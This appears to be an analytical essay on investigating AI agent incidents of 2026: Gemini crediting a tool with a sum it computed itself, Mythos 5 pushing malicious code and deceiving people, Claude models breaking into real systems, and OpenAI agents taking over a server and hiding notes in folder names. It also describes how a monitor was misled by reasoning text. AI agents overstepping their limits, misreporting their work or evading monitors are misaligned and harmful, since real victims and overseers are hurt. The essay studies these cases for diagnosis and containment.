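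*Is Gemini 3 scheming in the wild* examines a case where a route broke by accident. An official course from Google and its data science platform Kaggle included an agent that converted currencies. The instructions strictly prohibited the model from doing arithmetic and told it to use a calculation tool, but the tool sometimes returned a message that it had finished, without giving a number. In 16 of 20 such runs, Gemini 3 Pro worked out the amount itself. When it broke the rule, it never warned the user that anything had gone wrong, and it sometimes credited the tool with the result.

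In some runs, the model acknowledged in its reasoning text that it was breaking the rule in order to be helpful. The post calls this behavior "scheming-lite", though it states that there was no evidence of long-term planning or an independent misaligned goal. It presents selected passages of reasoning and does not count how often the model made such statements.

A commenter suspected that the model was confused, because its instructions were to stop if a tool reported an error, but this tool had reported success. The commenter wrote clearer instructions, which told the model to stop and alert the user if any tool seemed broken, and that this took precedence over completing the conversion. Violations fell from 100% to 0%. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* presents this as a finding about Gemini 3 Pro, but the commenter ran the test on Gemini 3.1 Pro because Gemini 3 Pro was no longer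 current. The older model would probably have behaved the same way, but nobody seems to have checked.

The reply argues that confusion and scheming can occur together. It says the ban on arithmetic was always clear and the model obeyed it until the tool failed. It also notes that the commenter wrote the new instructions knowing exactly what had gone wrong, and changed several things at once. Both sides have a point. Gemini seems to have known the rule but not what to do when the rule made the task impossible, and it ranked finishing the conversion above the ban until told otherwise.

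So Gemini did reroute, but toward the answer the user had asked for. Its silence is weak evidence of a hidden aim, because models rarely mention problems with their tools. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), search and coding tools returned corrupted results, and only 4.2% of the final answers that relied on those results included a warning to the user. But Gemini also credited the tool with a number it never produced, which is harder to excuse.

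When the tool failed in this setup, Gemini could only break the rule or leave the user without an answer. The test would be more informative with a second calculator that worked but took more steps. If Gemini used it, the model would seem to be pursuing both the answer and compliance with the rule. If it still did the sum without a calculator, helpfulness would no longer explain the violation.

### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

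In July 2026, agents that AISI was testing took harmful actions against real people and organizations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that seven models attempted cybersecurity challenges in 122 runs. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run.

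In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project, and a human maintainer rejected it. The agent then altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless, considered returning under a new identity, and tried to deceive people through other channels. These actions all served the same end, and a system stuck in a loop would have resubmitted the same work rather than try such varied approaches.

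AISI believes the agent acted "to complete the task it had been set". Nobody had told it to deceive anyone, and AISI describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task. In some runs, mistakes in the instructions had led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks encourage this behavior, but says they do not fully explain it, because in some runs the agent behaved this way even when it had everything it needed for the intended solution.

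This fits an agent pursuing its assigned task by unacceptable means better than one pursuing an unintended goal. But according to AISI's technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes, the agent chose the software project because it apparently believed, wrongly, that the project was connected to the challenge. It may also have believed that the whole scenario was fictional. AISI calls the evidence on this mixed and cannot say when, if ever, the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

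A system can therefore pursue an outcome competently while holding a false belief. Suppose investigators told a copy in a closed network that the project had nothing to do with the challenge. If the copy was pursuing the challenge, it should then leave that project alone. But it might attack another one, so correcting the belief would protect the maintainer without necessarily making the system safe.

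The 19 actions are not 19 separate signs of a goal, because most of them came from one sustained effort by one agent. The 10 runs were not fully independent either, because some agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left online. AISI's advice that containment must not depend on the model choosing to respect its limits applies to any test that breaks a route on purpose.

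### When rerouting misleads

In the Gemini and AISI cases, the agents took new routes toward their assigned tasks. Rerouting shows that an agent is pursuing some outcome, but not that the outcome is unintended. To test whether it is, investigators need a situation where the assigned task and the suspected goal require different actions. For the supply agent, they could close X only after the agent has emptied the central store and received new stock with no deadline.

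Ordinary error recovery can also look like pursuit of a particular goal. A capable agent will usually try something else when a tool fails, whatever it is working on. This is useful behavior and does not require an unusual goal. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, models used their tools more when the results were corrupted, and nearly every model did so in the coding tasks. The paper suggests that the models may have detected a problem.

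As a control, testers can also break a route that serves none of the candidate goals, such as the page where the supply agent looks up warehouse phone numbers. If copies of the agent search just as hard for another source of phone numbers as they do for a replacement for X, the amount of searching is weak evidence of how much they value the recorded rate. Their choice of the depot over four other options would still need an explanation.

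An agent can also have a goal and fail to reroute because it doesn't notice that the route is broken. *When Tools Lie* (2026) gave two of Anthropic's models math problems and a tool that sometimes returned plausible but false results. Both models solved every graded problem when the results were correct. When the results were false, Haiku, the less capable model, solved 21 of 29, and Sonnet solved 22 of 27. The paper concludes that false results hurt the less capable model's performance substantially more, though with so few trials the difference could easily be due to chance. Both models presumably still had the goal of answering correctly, in whatever sense they had it before. Investigators who close X should therefore make sure that the system reports the closure plainly and that each copy has read the message.

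Other agents notice the break but lack the skill to find a way round it. Investigators can check for this by telling some copies to use the depot and seeing whether they can. If they can't, their failure to choose it isn't evidence of what they are aiming for. Weak and strong models may differ in more than skill, however. *Model Incrimination* reports that reward hacking (getting a high score by unintended means) is strategic in frontier models but not in weaker ones.

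A ministry should repeat the test every time it upgrades the model behind its agent, even if nothing has gone wrong since the last upgrade. If closing X stopped the old model only because it could not find the depot, a more capable model might find it within a day.

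## A worked case: Anthropic's tests on its own agents' break-ins

Anthropic ran most of these tests on its own Claude models in 2026, after the models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. It had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, so confusion was the obvious explanation, and Anthropic gave roughly that explanation in July. It withdrew much of that explanation in September, after restarting copies of the models from points in the transcripts and changing what they saw.

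Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents. In each, a model had to break into a fictional organization's machine and retrieve a flag. A configuration error had left the exercise connected to the internet, and the instructions did not limit where the model could look.

| Model | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside machines installed, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | Time ran out while it was preparing another package |
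| Internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5 | Lost its target when the machine shut down on schedule, then tried to enter neighboring systems and got into one | It recognized a real company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Failed to find the flag, then attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one | The company's system stopped responding |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Accidentally made its own target unreachable, tried to quit, then broke into someone else's machine | It used up its token budget |

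Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four separate runs, and the table describes the most aggressive of them. Anthropic has not yet studied the Opus 4.6 incident in the same depth, because an AI search of about 141,000 transcripts missed it and it was discovered only in August.

### The explanation Anthropic gave in July

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) called the events "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model through a test.) The models believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they reached were simulated. The main evidence was their chain of thought, which repeatedly described the internet as part of the exercise. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the research model, its newest, had stopped on its own. Forkast, a news site, objected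 that the behavior Anthropic described was more complicated than an infrastructure failure.

Restarting copies of the models could test both of Anthropic's claims. If Mythos 5 attacked because it thought nothing was real, evidence that the systems were real should have stopped it. If the research model would reliably stop when it recognized a real company, most copies restarted from that moment should stop too.

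Anthropic used four methods and gave limits for each:

| Method | Procedure | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the chain of thought | Compare the model's stated reasons with its actions | Models do not write down everything they are thinking |
| Follow-up questions | Cut the transcript at some point, add a question from a human and sample the answer | The wording affects the answer, and the answer may be biased |
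| Resampling | Edit the transcript and restart the model, with another Claude model inventing tool results in longer replays | Edits and invented results may look unrepresentative, and copies may be continuing bad behavior that is already in the record |
| Interpretability | Translate the network's internal activity into words | One tool can make things up, and the other gives only a score for single words |

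Anthropic says it trusts the first two methods most, because researchers have the most experience with them. This is surprising, because the July mistake came from believing the chain of thought. Resampling seems the better guide to what caused the models' actions, since it doesn't depend on their self-reports.

AI graders scored most of the results, and Anthropic puts more weight on comparisons between conditions than on any single rate. Rates varied even between two experiments that both restarted Mythos 5 from the moment it was about to commit to the malicious package. About 45% of unedited copies went ahead in one experiment and about 77% in the other. The experiments ran for different numbers of turns and may have counted different actions.

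### Changing the evidence that the systems were real

Anthropic first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognize the real internet. It showed fresh copies of the model each tool result from the incident, one at a time and without the earlier context, and asked whether the result came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real. During the incident, the model had clearly labeled the evidence as real in only three cases, or 1%. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question in the remaining 27%.

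The comparison is a little unfair to the original model because nobody had asked it the question, though it did comment on nearly three-quarters of the results and almost always reached the same conclusion. A bigger problem is that the fresh copies had not seen the instruction saying there was no internet access. Anyone who had read it would reasonably discount some signs that the environment was real, especially since cybersecurity exercises often include realistic details. Showing copies each result together with the original instructions would separate this reasonable doubt from a bias that built up during the run.

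Mythos 5's behavior in the resampling tests is harder to excuse. Anthropic restarted the model from two points, one before it had done any harm and one just before it committed to its plan. Anthropic then edited the tool results to make the systems look more real or more fake, for example by changing their security certificates. From the later point, signs that the systems were real raised the share of copies that said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but about 45% of copies acted outside the exercise regardless of the edits. From the earlier point, roughly 74% to 89% did so, and the edits had no clear effect.

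The model's stated belief changed a great deal, but its actions did not. If the attack had depended on the belief that everything was simulated, weakening that belief should have weakened the attack.

A blunter edit did work. Anthropic added one line to a tool result, stating that the machine was live on the public internet and was not a replica. No copy then published the package by the original route, although 22% looked for a simulated way to publish it. Those copies were still pursuing the task but also trying to avoid real systems, which a completely indifferent agent would have had no reason to do.

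### Questioning a paused copy

Anthropic paused copies of Mythos 5 at many points in their work and asked, as a follow-up question, whether their actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to the malicious package, the copies acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of answers. The share fell to about 15% by the 250th action and was near zero when the model published the package, around the 1,400th action.

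The share of answers acknowledging real effects later rose again, from near zero to about 40%, after a compaction, in which a summary replaces a long message history to save space. An earlier compaction had brought no such recovery, so the rise does not clearly show that the accumulated history had been sustaining the bias. The agent's behavior did not improve along with its answers, as it was working on its second malicious package at the time.

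The answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers and 27% of answers to a question described as a private note. When a copy admitted some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was carrying on. The model retracted the admission and insisted that everything was simulated in 56% of these cases, and stopped or scaled down its plans in only 7%. One copy put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was proceeding, it called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2%.

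These answers contradict one another, so they can't all be honest reports of a belief. Anthropic also found that rewording a question could change the reply. The answers are therefore poor evidence of what the model really thought, but they strongly suggest that an operator could not have relied on asking it.

The research model answered more frankly, but its answers had little more effect on what it did. In 225 of 300 answers, it said it would not proceed against a target it knew to be real. In 210 of those 225 cases, it continued with the task anyway, usually by arguing that its targets were simulated or by narrowing what it would do.

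Results from Anthropic's interpretability tools suggested that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not write down. In 44 of 234 actions where the reasoning text called the environment simulated, the tool's description of the internal activity indicated that the environment was real. The tools also found signs of rationalization in 4% of 2,430 follow-up answers. But a model writing out an argument for continuing will produce internal activity that looks like "building a justification". Anthropic treats these results as inconclusive on their own, which seems right.

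The reasoning text also misled an AI monitor that Anthropic uses to look for sabotage and recklessness. The monitor flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when it could not read the chain of thought, but only about 1% when it could, because the talk of simulation led it to treat the actions as harmless. METR's reviewers had found the AI they used to read the Hugging Face transcripts similarly easy to mislead. Hiding the reasoning from every reviewer would be a mistake, though, because the same monitor caught the research model only when that model wrote about the harm it had caused.

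### Momentum

Anthropic suspected that Mythos 5 was continuing largely because it had already started. To test this, Anthropic restarted copies of the model near harmful actions and inserted a user message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. It varied how many turns of the model's own work came between the message and the restart.

| Turns between the reminder and the next action | Copies that stopped |
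|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the research model and Opus 4.7. The fall from 90% to 40% is unlikely to be due to chance even if each figure comes from only 20 replays, but the differences among the last three reminders could be due to chance.

The experiment shows that a reminder becomes less effective, but not why. The model's own activity may override it, as Anthropic thinks, or any instruction may have less effect as more text follows it. The intervening turns also seem to come from the original transcript, so a copy given an early reminder continues from a history in which it has already ignored that reminder without consequences. In a live run, most copies would have stopped at once and never produced that history. Filling the gap with harmless work would help distinguish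 these explanations. If a reminder followed by three turns of ordinary file-sorting still stopped 90% of copies, the harmful activity itself would be the cause.

If momentum means only that a language model tends to extend the text in front of it, then it is an alternative to goal pursuit, because the outcome does not affect what the model does. The stuck loops in the block-measuring tests were of this kind. Mythos 5's behavior was more varied. After settling on the package, it spent more than 1,300 actions getting it published. It tried many email providers, looked for a phone number and then for money to pay for one, and finally went back and found an email service that worked. A tendency to continue the text does not explain why all of these steps led toward publishing the package.

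Momentum can still explain why Mythos 5 kept to its plan for hours. An agent pursuing only the flag should have reconsidered the plan as it took more effort and its premise became less believable. It seems most likely that the assigned task explains which steps the model took, and that momentum explains why warnings had so little effect once it had chosen a route.

A cleaner test would let the agent find the flag halfway through. An agent pursuing the flag would then abandon the package immediately, while one just following its own plan would still publish it. Anthropic does not report such an experiment.

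Later replays of another incident fit the idea of momentum, though not perfectly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines Mythos 5's attempt to get harmful code into a public software project. This was one of nine runs out of 43 in which the model went beyond the scope of AISI's test. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), the model began the attack in 83% of replays. Editing its notes beforehand to warn of harm to real people cut this to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, or 5% when Anthropic inserted explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers.

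AISI ran a similar test and got a different result. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that AISI repeatedly edited the summary of the model's earlier work to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the rate of attack did not fall. AISI also gave the model evidence that an attack would cause real harm, so a missing warning does not explain the difference. The setups may explain it, since Anthropic replayed the transcript of the original incident, whereas AISI used simulated replications and started the model from a standard summary of its earlier actions.

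### Losing the target and being allowed to quit

The research model's original target shut down after 24 hours, which cut off the model's route to the flag. The model first used roughly 50,000 tokens to reason about whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that it was inside a replica of the whole internet. Copies that replayed this deliberation reached the same conclusion 75% of the time. The model then searched the surrounding network for substitute targets and decided that the neighboring systems were targets for other competitors.

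In July, the most reassuring fact about this run was that the model eventually stood down. Anthropic restarted copies from the point where the model had recognized a real company and let them take up to ten more actions. Only 5.5% stood down, so the original ending may have been luck. If each stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, half the copies would have stopped after about 120 actions. But if a copy decided based on the same considerations each time, one that carried on once might carry on indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

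Evidence did have some influence. When Anthropic replaced the real company's name with a fictitious one, no copies stood down. When it started the model's reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, all of them stood down. The second result is weaker than it looks because the model was continuing a thought that Anthropic had written for it, and even a neutral opening raised the rate of standing down to 14%.

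Anthropic then added instructions saying that if a fault in the environment had made the task impossible, the model could end the run with a command, without penalty, as long as it gave a valid reason. Every copy restarted from the point where the target was lost quit within four turns. Of the copies restarted from the later deliberation about whether the internet was real, 40% quit within ten turns. The drop is consistent with momentum, but by then the model had also found new places to look and may no longer have considered the task impossible.

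The early version of Opus 4.6 ended up in much the same situation by accident. After making its target unreachable, it tried to abort the task, but another configuration error stopped the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times during the run. These attempts make it hard to describe the agent as bent on causing harm, although it did break into somebody's machine.

Anthropic also checked which of the models' actions the safety filter from its coding product, Claude Code, would have blocked. The filter would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of the research model's, because so much of what the research model did looked like an ordinary exercise. In a small number of replays, the models responded differently to being blocked. Mythos 5 often tried a similar action, which the filter blocked again. Opus 4.7 usually gave up its attack on the real company and went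 back to gathering information. The research model rarely tried to continue.

### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

Opus 4.7 wrote that it had reached a real website with real users, and it never claimed that its target was simulated. When Anthropic paused it and asked, it said in 89% of answers that the company was real and in 75% that it had permission to enter the company's system. It had assumed that the organizers had arranged this permission, since the site was reachable and had the right name.

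If that assumption was behind the attack, proof that the company was real should make no difference, while signs that access was forbidden should. Anthropic tried both:

| Edit to the transcript | Copies that only read pages or data | Copies that went further, such as changing data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 21% |
| Record showing that the company had existed for years | 50% | 17% |
| Notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 21% | 2% |
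| Message from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

This is the clearest result in the assessment, because one kind of edit left the behavior unchanged and the other nearly eliminated it. The percentages are consistent with 48 replays per condition. If that was the sample size, the true rate behind the zeros could be as high as about 6%. A direct order also stops many agents that were never confused, so the notice on the company's system is the more informative of the two edits that worked.

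Opus 4.7 was careless as well as mistaken. It questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5% of replays, although it could answer the question when asked. Each time Anthropic asked who had given the permission and whether it covered a real company's system, the model conceded that it did not.

### Newer models and simulated replications

Anthropic also put newer models into the old transcripts. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, about 23% of Mythos 5 copies held back on the next turn, compared with about 85% of Claude Mythos 5.1 copies and all Claude Opus 5 copies. The ranking did not carry over to every incident. In the research model's transcript, Opus 5 almost never held back when the attack on the neighboring systems began. A model that continues another model's transcript may behave differently from one that got into the situation by itself.

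To avoid that problem, Anthropic built simulated scenarios and let each model start from the beginning. The main scenario was a hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. An AI auditor ran the simulation and tried to bring out bad behavior, so the rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of 150 runs. The rate was 33% for Mythos 5.1, 31% for Opus 5, and 12% for Claude Sonnet 5, the lowest.

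In a second scenario, models were given ordinary engineering work that they could finish only by probing or breaking out of their sandbox, the closed environment they ran in. Mythos 5 attempted this in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic's chart shows a higher rate, 70%, for the older Sonnet 4.6, although Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst model here too. The third scenario was a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack. None of the eight released models that Anthropic tested carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat for reward did so in 38% of runs.

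In all the severely harmful runs in the hacking scenario, the models correctly described the environment, or at least the people in it, as fake. The same reasoning that looks like an excuse on the real internet is a correct inference in a replication, so these rates don't measure how often the models would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators still treat such behavior as important evidence of misalignment, because Mythos 5 often justified its conclusion with invalid arguments and often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

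The same doubt applies to the improvement in newer models. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether these models improved because of better training or because they were aware of being evaluated.

Anthropic has some evidence that training affects biased reasoning. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with a few deliberately impossible tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure. Employees found the version without these tasks more usable, so Anthropic released that one, which it now considers a mistake. Anthropic later took a copy of Mythos 5 from partway through training and trained it with a wider set of such tasks. This copy's median score for biased reasoning was 2 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4 for the released model.

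Anthropic found no single cause of the bias, but it did find that in about 0.025% of training episodes, Mythos 5 had excused reckless acts because a website was simulated. Those websites were in fact simulated. Anthropic suggests that models trained mostly in simulations may assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. That would resemble the CoinRun agent's trouble with the coin, because "this is a simulation" was reliably true in training and then became false without warning. However, these excuses became rarer as Mythos 5's training went on, so training does not seem to have steadily rewarded them.

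### The revised conclusion and the five explanations

In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on their own statements. It now attributes the incidents to recklessness in pursuit of the task and to biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified what they were doing. It does not consider this a new kind of misalignment. It found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight.

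We can test that conclusion against the five explanations for the supply agent's shipments. Random error explains the break-ins poorly, because Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four separate runs, and The Indian Express reports that in AISI's tests Mythos 5's mistakes about whether its targets were real all went in one direction. Only the research model's decision to stop looks like chance.

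A stuck rule such as "anything I can reach is part of the exercise" would explain much of what Opus 4.7 and the early Opus 4.6 did. But Opus 4.7 changed its behavior after a notice refused it access, which it would not have done if it had been following that rule blindly. And no simple rule produces Mythos 5's long search for a way to register an account.

Confusion explains Opus 4.7's behavior fairly well, since the attack mostly stopped when Anthropic corrected the belief about permission. It explains the research model's behavior less well and Mythos 5's poorly. A plain enough correction stopped all three, which could suggest that all three were confused. But when Anthropic showed the research model unambiguous evidence that its targets were real, no copies attacked them, and every copy then looked for other targets that might be simulated. Anthropic thinks a model in that state is likely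 to mistake another real system for a fake one. The false belief came partly from the task, and correcting it once would not have kept the next victim safe.

The remaining explanation is that the agents pursued their assigned task by unacceptable means. This is close to Anthropic's own conclusion and explains more of the behavior than the alternatives. It predicts that the agents would persist, switch to substitute targets, and keep returning to the belief that they were in a simulation when they needed it to continue the task. It was also plausible beforehand, because Anthropic had reported that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, sometimes took concerning actions to work around obstacles to its task.

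The evidence against an unintended goal is weaker than Anthropic's wording suggests. Throughout these incidents, capturing the flag would have served both the assigned task and any wish to score well, so the transcripts are consistent with either motive. The exit test comes closest to distinguishing them, and the research model's willingness to quit is good evidence that it had no independent interest in breaking into things. But Anthropic had promised not to penalize quitting, so an agent that cared only about its score would also have quit. A better test would keep quitting as an honest option but penalize it, for example by counting it as a failed attempt. Score-seeking is worth testing for because the model trained to cheat for reward had a 38% attack rate.

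Anthropic also reports no exit test for Mythos 5, the model that worries it most.

### Independent evidence so far

AISI's investigation is the closest thing to an outside check, although it concerns a different incident. Järviniemi and colleagues agree that Mythos 5 gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated, and they found similar results in models from other developers. Anthropic's replays of the same incident showed a wider gap between models. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

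METR is supposed to provide the direct check. Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents independently, initially for eight weeks. METR gets access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who may share confidential information. These terms are much broader than those METR had for the Hugging Face attack. METR does not seem to have published any findings on the incidents by mid-November 2026. Its November 5 report on how Anthropic uses AI in its own research is a separate project, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

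In July, Anthropic said it was discussing terms that would let METR run the models as well as read the transcripts. If METR has that access, the most useful experiment it could add is to offer Mythos 5 a way to quit, once with no penalty and once with a penalty.

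## Which tests can be run on deployed systems during a crisis

Anthropic had full transcripts, could test its own models, and had no medical supplies depending on the answer, yet it did not correct its July explanation until September. A health ministry in an epidemic may have only hours to decide whether its supply agent can keep placing orders.

The table ranks the main tests by how soon they give a result. The times are rough estimates that apply if the ministry has saved the agent's records and already has a stand-in for the ordering system.

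| Test | Time | Who can run it | Runs needed | Danger to the public | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the log | Minutes | Operator, or a regulator that obtains the log | None | None | Ignorance of a fact the agent has already read |
| Comparing copies | Minutes | Operator | None | None | A cause common to all copies, if only some fail |
| Clarifying an instruction | Minutes | Operator | One live agent, or about 20 copies | Low while people approve each order | Confusion about that instruction, if the harm continues |
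| Withdrawing a permission and watching | Minutes to start, hours to watch | Operator | One live agent | Depends on how much people rely on the service | A rule that names the blocked route, if the agent finds another |
| Replaying the situation | Hours | Operator with a working copy, otherwise the developer | 30 to 60 | None if isolated | Random error as the main cause |
| Changing one input | Hours | The same | About 50 per version | None if isolated | That input as the main cause |
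| Closing a route in a copy | Hours | The same | About 60 | None if isolated | A rule that names the route |
| Factorial test | Days to weeks | Developer, or researchers with access to the model | Hundreds or more | None if isolated | A large effect from any factor tested |
| Full simulation with outside review | Weeks to months | Developer and outside investigators | Thousands | None if isolated | Explanations that hold in only one setting |

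An operator can run the four quickest tests without outside help. The others require running the model again, so a hospital that rents its agent from a software company would need that company's help, and perhaps the model developer's too.

Regulators usually have even less access. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, interviewed 14 practitioners about detecting AI systems that operate outside human control. They concluded that public information cannot reveal a loss of control in real time, partly because many of the most diagnostic records are proprietary. A regulator that wants to help on the first day of a crisis therefore needs to secure the right to see the logs beforehand.

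An operator can quickly clarify an instruction, but should keep watching the agent after its next action, because Anthropic's reminders to Mythos 5 lost much of their effect after one more turn of work.

The incidents of 2026 support these rough time estimates. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack, an alert on July 5 led responders to Artifactory, the server the agents installed software packages from. That same day, the responders found signs that someone had taken over the server, and they disconnected it, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Explaining the agents' behavior took much longer. Wijk and colleagues first visited OpenAI on July 29, finished their last visit on August 16 and published on August 26.

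### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A failure in ordinary trading software shows the danger of repairing a live system. On August 1, 2012, the brokerage Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted orders to the US stock market in about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the trouble began with a botched update.

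Knight used eight servers to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. A technician copied new code to seven of the servers but missed the eighth, which still had a function called Power Peg that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on. When orders arrived with that setting, seven servers handled them correctly and the eighth started Power Peg.

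Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded so that it would stop when a customer's order was complete. Knight moved that count to another part of the software in 2005 and didn't retest Power Peg, which now had nothing to make it stop. It produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

Knight's server kept sending orders after the customers' orders were complete, as one would expect from a stuck loop. Another part of the system had registered that the orders were complete, but that information never reached the server. Someone who saw only the trades might have thought a determined buyer was making them.

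Knight had some warning before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. Starting at about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit, but their monitoring tool did not display the limit or block further orders.

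The technology team then looked for the fault while the servers stayed connected to the market. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers still contained Power Peg, so incoming orders set it off there as well.

The SEC does not explain this choice, but the newest change must have been an obvious suspect. Comparing the servers would have ruled it out, because the servers with the new code were working and the one without it was not. Staff may not have had time to compare them, since they could not quickly trace where the positions were coming from. The repair then gave the working servers the same fault, so the comparison was no longer useful.

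Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute over 45 minutes. At that rate, two minutes of trading cost more than the $12 million Knight agreed to pay to settle the charges (SEC, 2013).

The SEC concluded that Knight's technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Operators of AI agents need the same guidance. They should first stop the agent's actions from taking effect, then try any repair on an isolated copy. When they change the live system, they should change one copy at a time and preserve the state of at least one working copy and one failing copy.

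### Why containment should not wait for a diagnosis

If the ministry withdraws the supply agent's permission to place orders, new shipments to warehouse X stop, whether they were caused by random error, a stuck rule or an unintended goal. The diagnosis mainly affects what the ministry should do next.

Suppose that suspending the agent for a day would delay 20 urgent deliveries, while leaving a faulty agent running would delay 200. Suspension then delays fewer deliveries on average if the agent has more than a 10% chance of being faulty. With X already overflowing, the chance is far higher than that. The calculation doesn't depend on why the agent is faulty.

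OpenAI's experience shows how a partial diagnosis can delay containment. On June 27, a monitoring tool detected scanning inside the research network. Responders correctly traced it to a hacking evaluation whose agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory the day before, and they kept using it until July 4, when the volume of their activity made the server unavailable. The advice is understandable because the evaluation was supposed to involve hacking, but tracing the scanning to the evaluation did not mean the agents' activity was safe.

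Hugging Face contained the attack before it knew who was responsible. It ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, and still had not identified the attacker when it disclosed the attack on July 16, The Record reported.

OpenAI also did not know at first that the agents were its own. According to the timeline in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 16 after hearing about the attack. It realized that its own agents were responsible only on July 20, when it asked for help revoking some stolen Hugging Face credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. Waiting to find out whose agents they were could have left them in Hugging Face's systems for another week. They had taken about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half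 days, according to The Decoder, or roughly five a minute.

Delay can put the evidence at risk too. The agents also broke into OpenAI's systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including sensor credentials from its security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An agent with such credentials might be able to interfere with that monitoring. METR argued in October that companies should treat the tools they use to observe agents as security-critical infrastructure.

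The main argument for waiting is the risk of false alarms. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* warns that too many would make model forensics unworkable, because each investigation takes so much labor. But a short suspension takes much less labor and is easy to reverse, so operators can reasonably suspend an agent on evidence that would not justify a full investigation.

### Containment as an obstacle test

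Withdrawing a permission puts an obstacle in the agent's way, so its response is evidence about what it is pursuing. Investigators should write down what each explanation of the agent's behavior predicts, change one permission at a time if safety allows, and log everything the agent tries, including requests that fail.

| Containment step | What it prevents | What the aftermath can reveal |
|---|---|---|
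| Hold every order for human approval | Shipments that nobody has approved | Where the agent would send goods, and how it responds to refusal |
| Withdraw permission to ship to X | New shipments to X | Whether the agent chooses another site, and which one |
| Cap the size of each order | Single large mistakes | Whether the agent splits its orders |
| Shut the agent down | Everything the agent does | Whether the harm stops without the agent |

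A shutdown gives the strongest protection but also ends the behavior that investigators want to observe. If new orders for X still appear after the shutdown, investigators know that someone or something else is placing them.

Holding every order for approval is usually the better first step, because no truck leaves without a person's consent and investigators can still see what the agent would have done. Reviewers should give the same short refusal each time, because explaining that X is full tests the agent differently from simply clicking "no".

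OpenAI's containment of July 5 and 6 was an unplanned test of this kind. OpenAI removed the credential that the agents had shared, blocked the vulnerable parts of Artifactory and restricted what agents could request from it. Evaluations resumed on July 7. By July 8, agents had reached the public internet and were passing notes again, this time in folder names. On July 9, OpenAI's network controls blocked another agent's connection, and the agent got out through other weak points in Artifactory.

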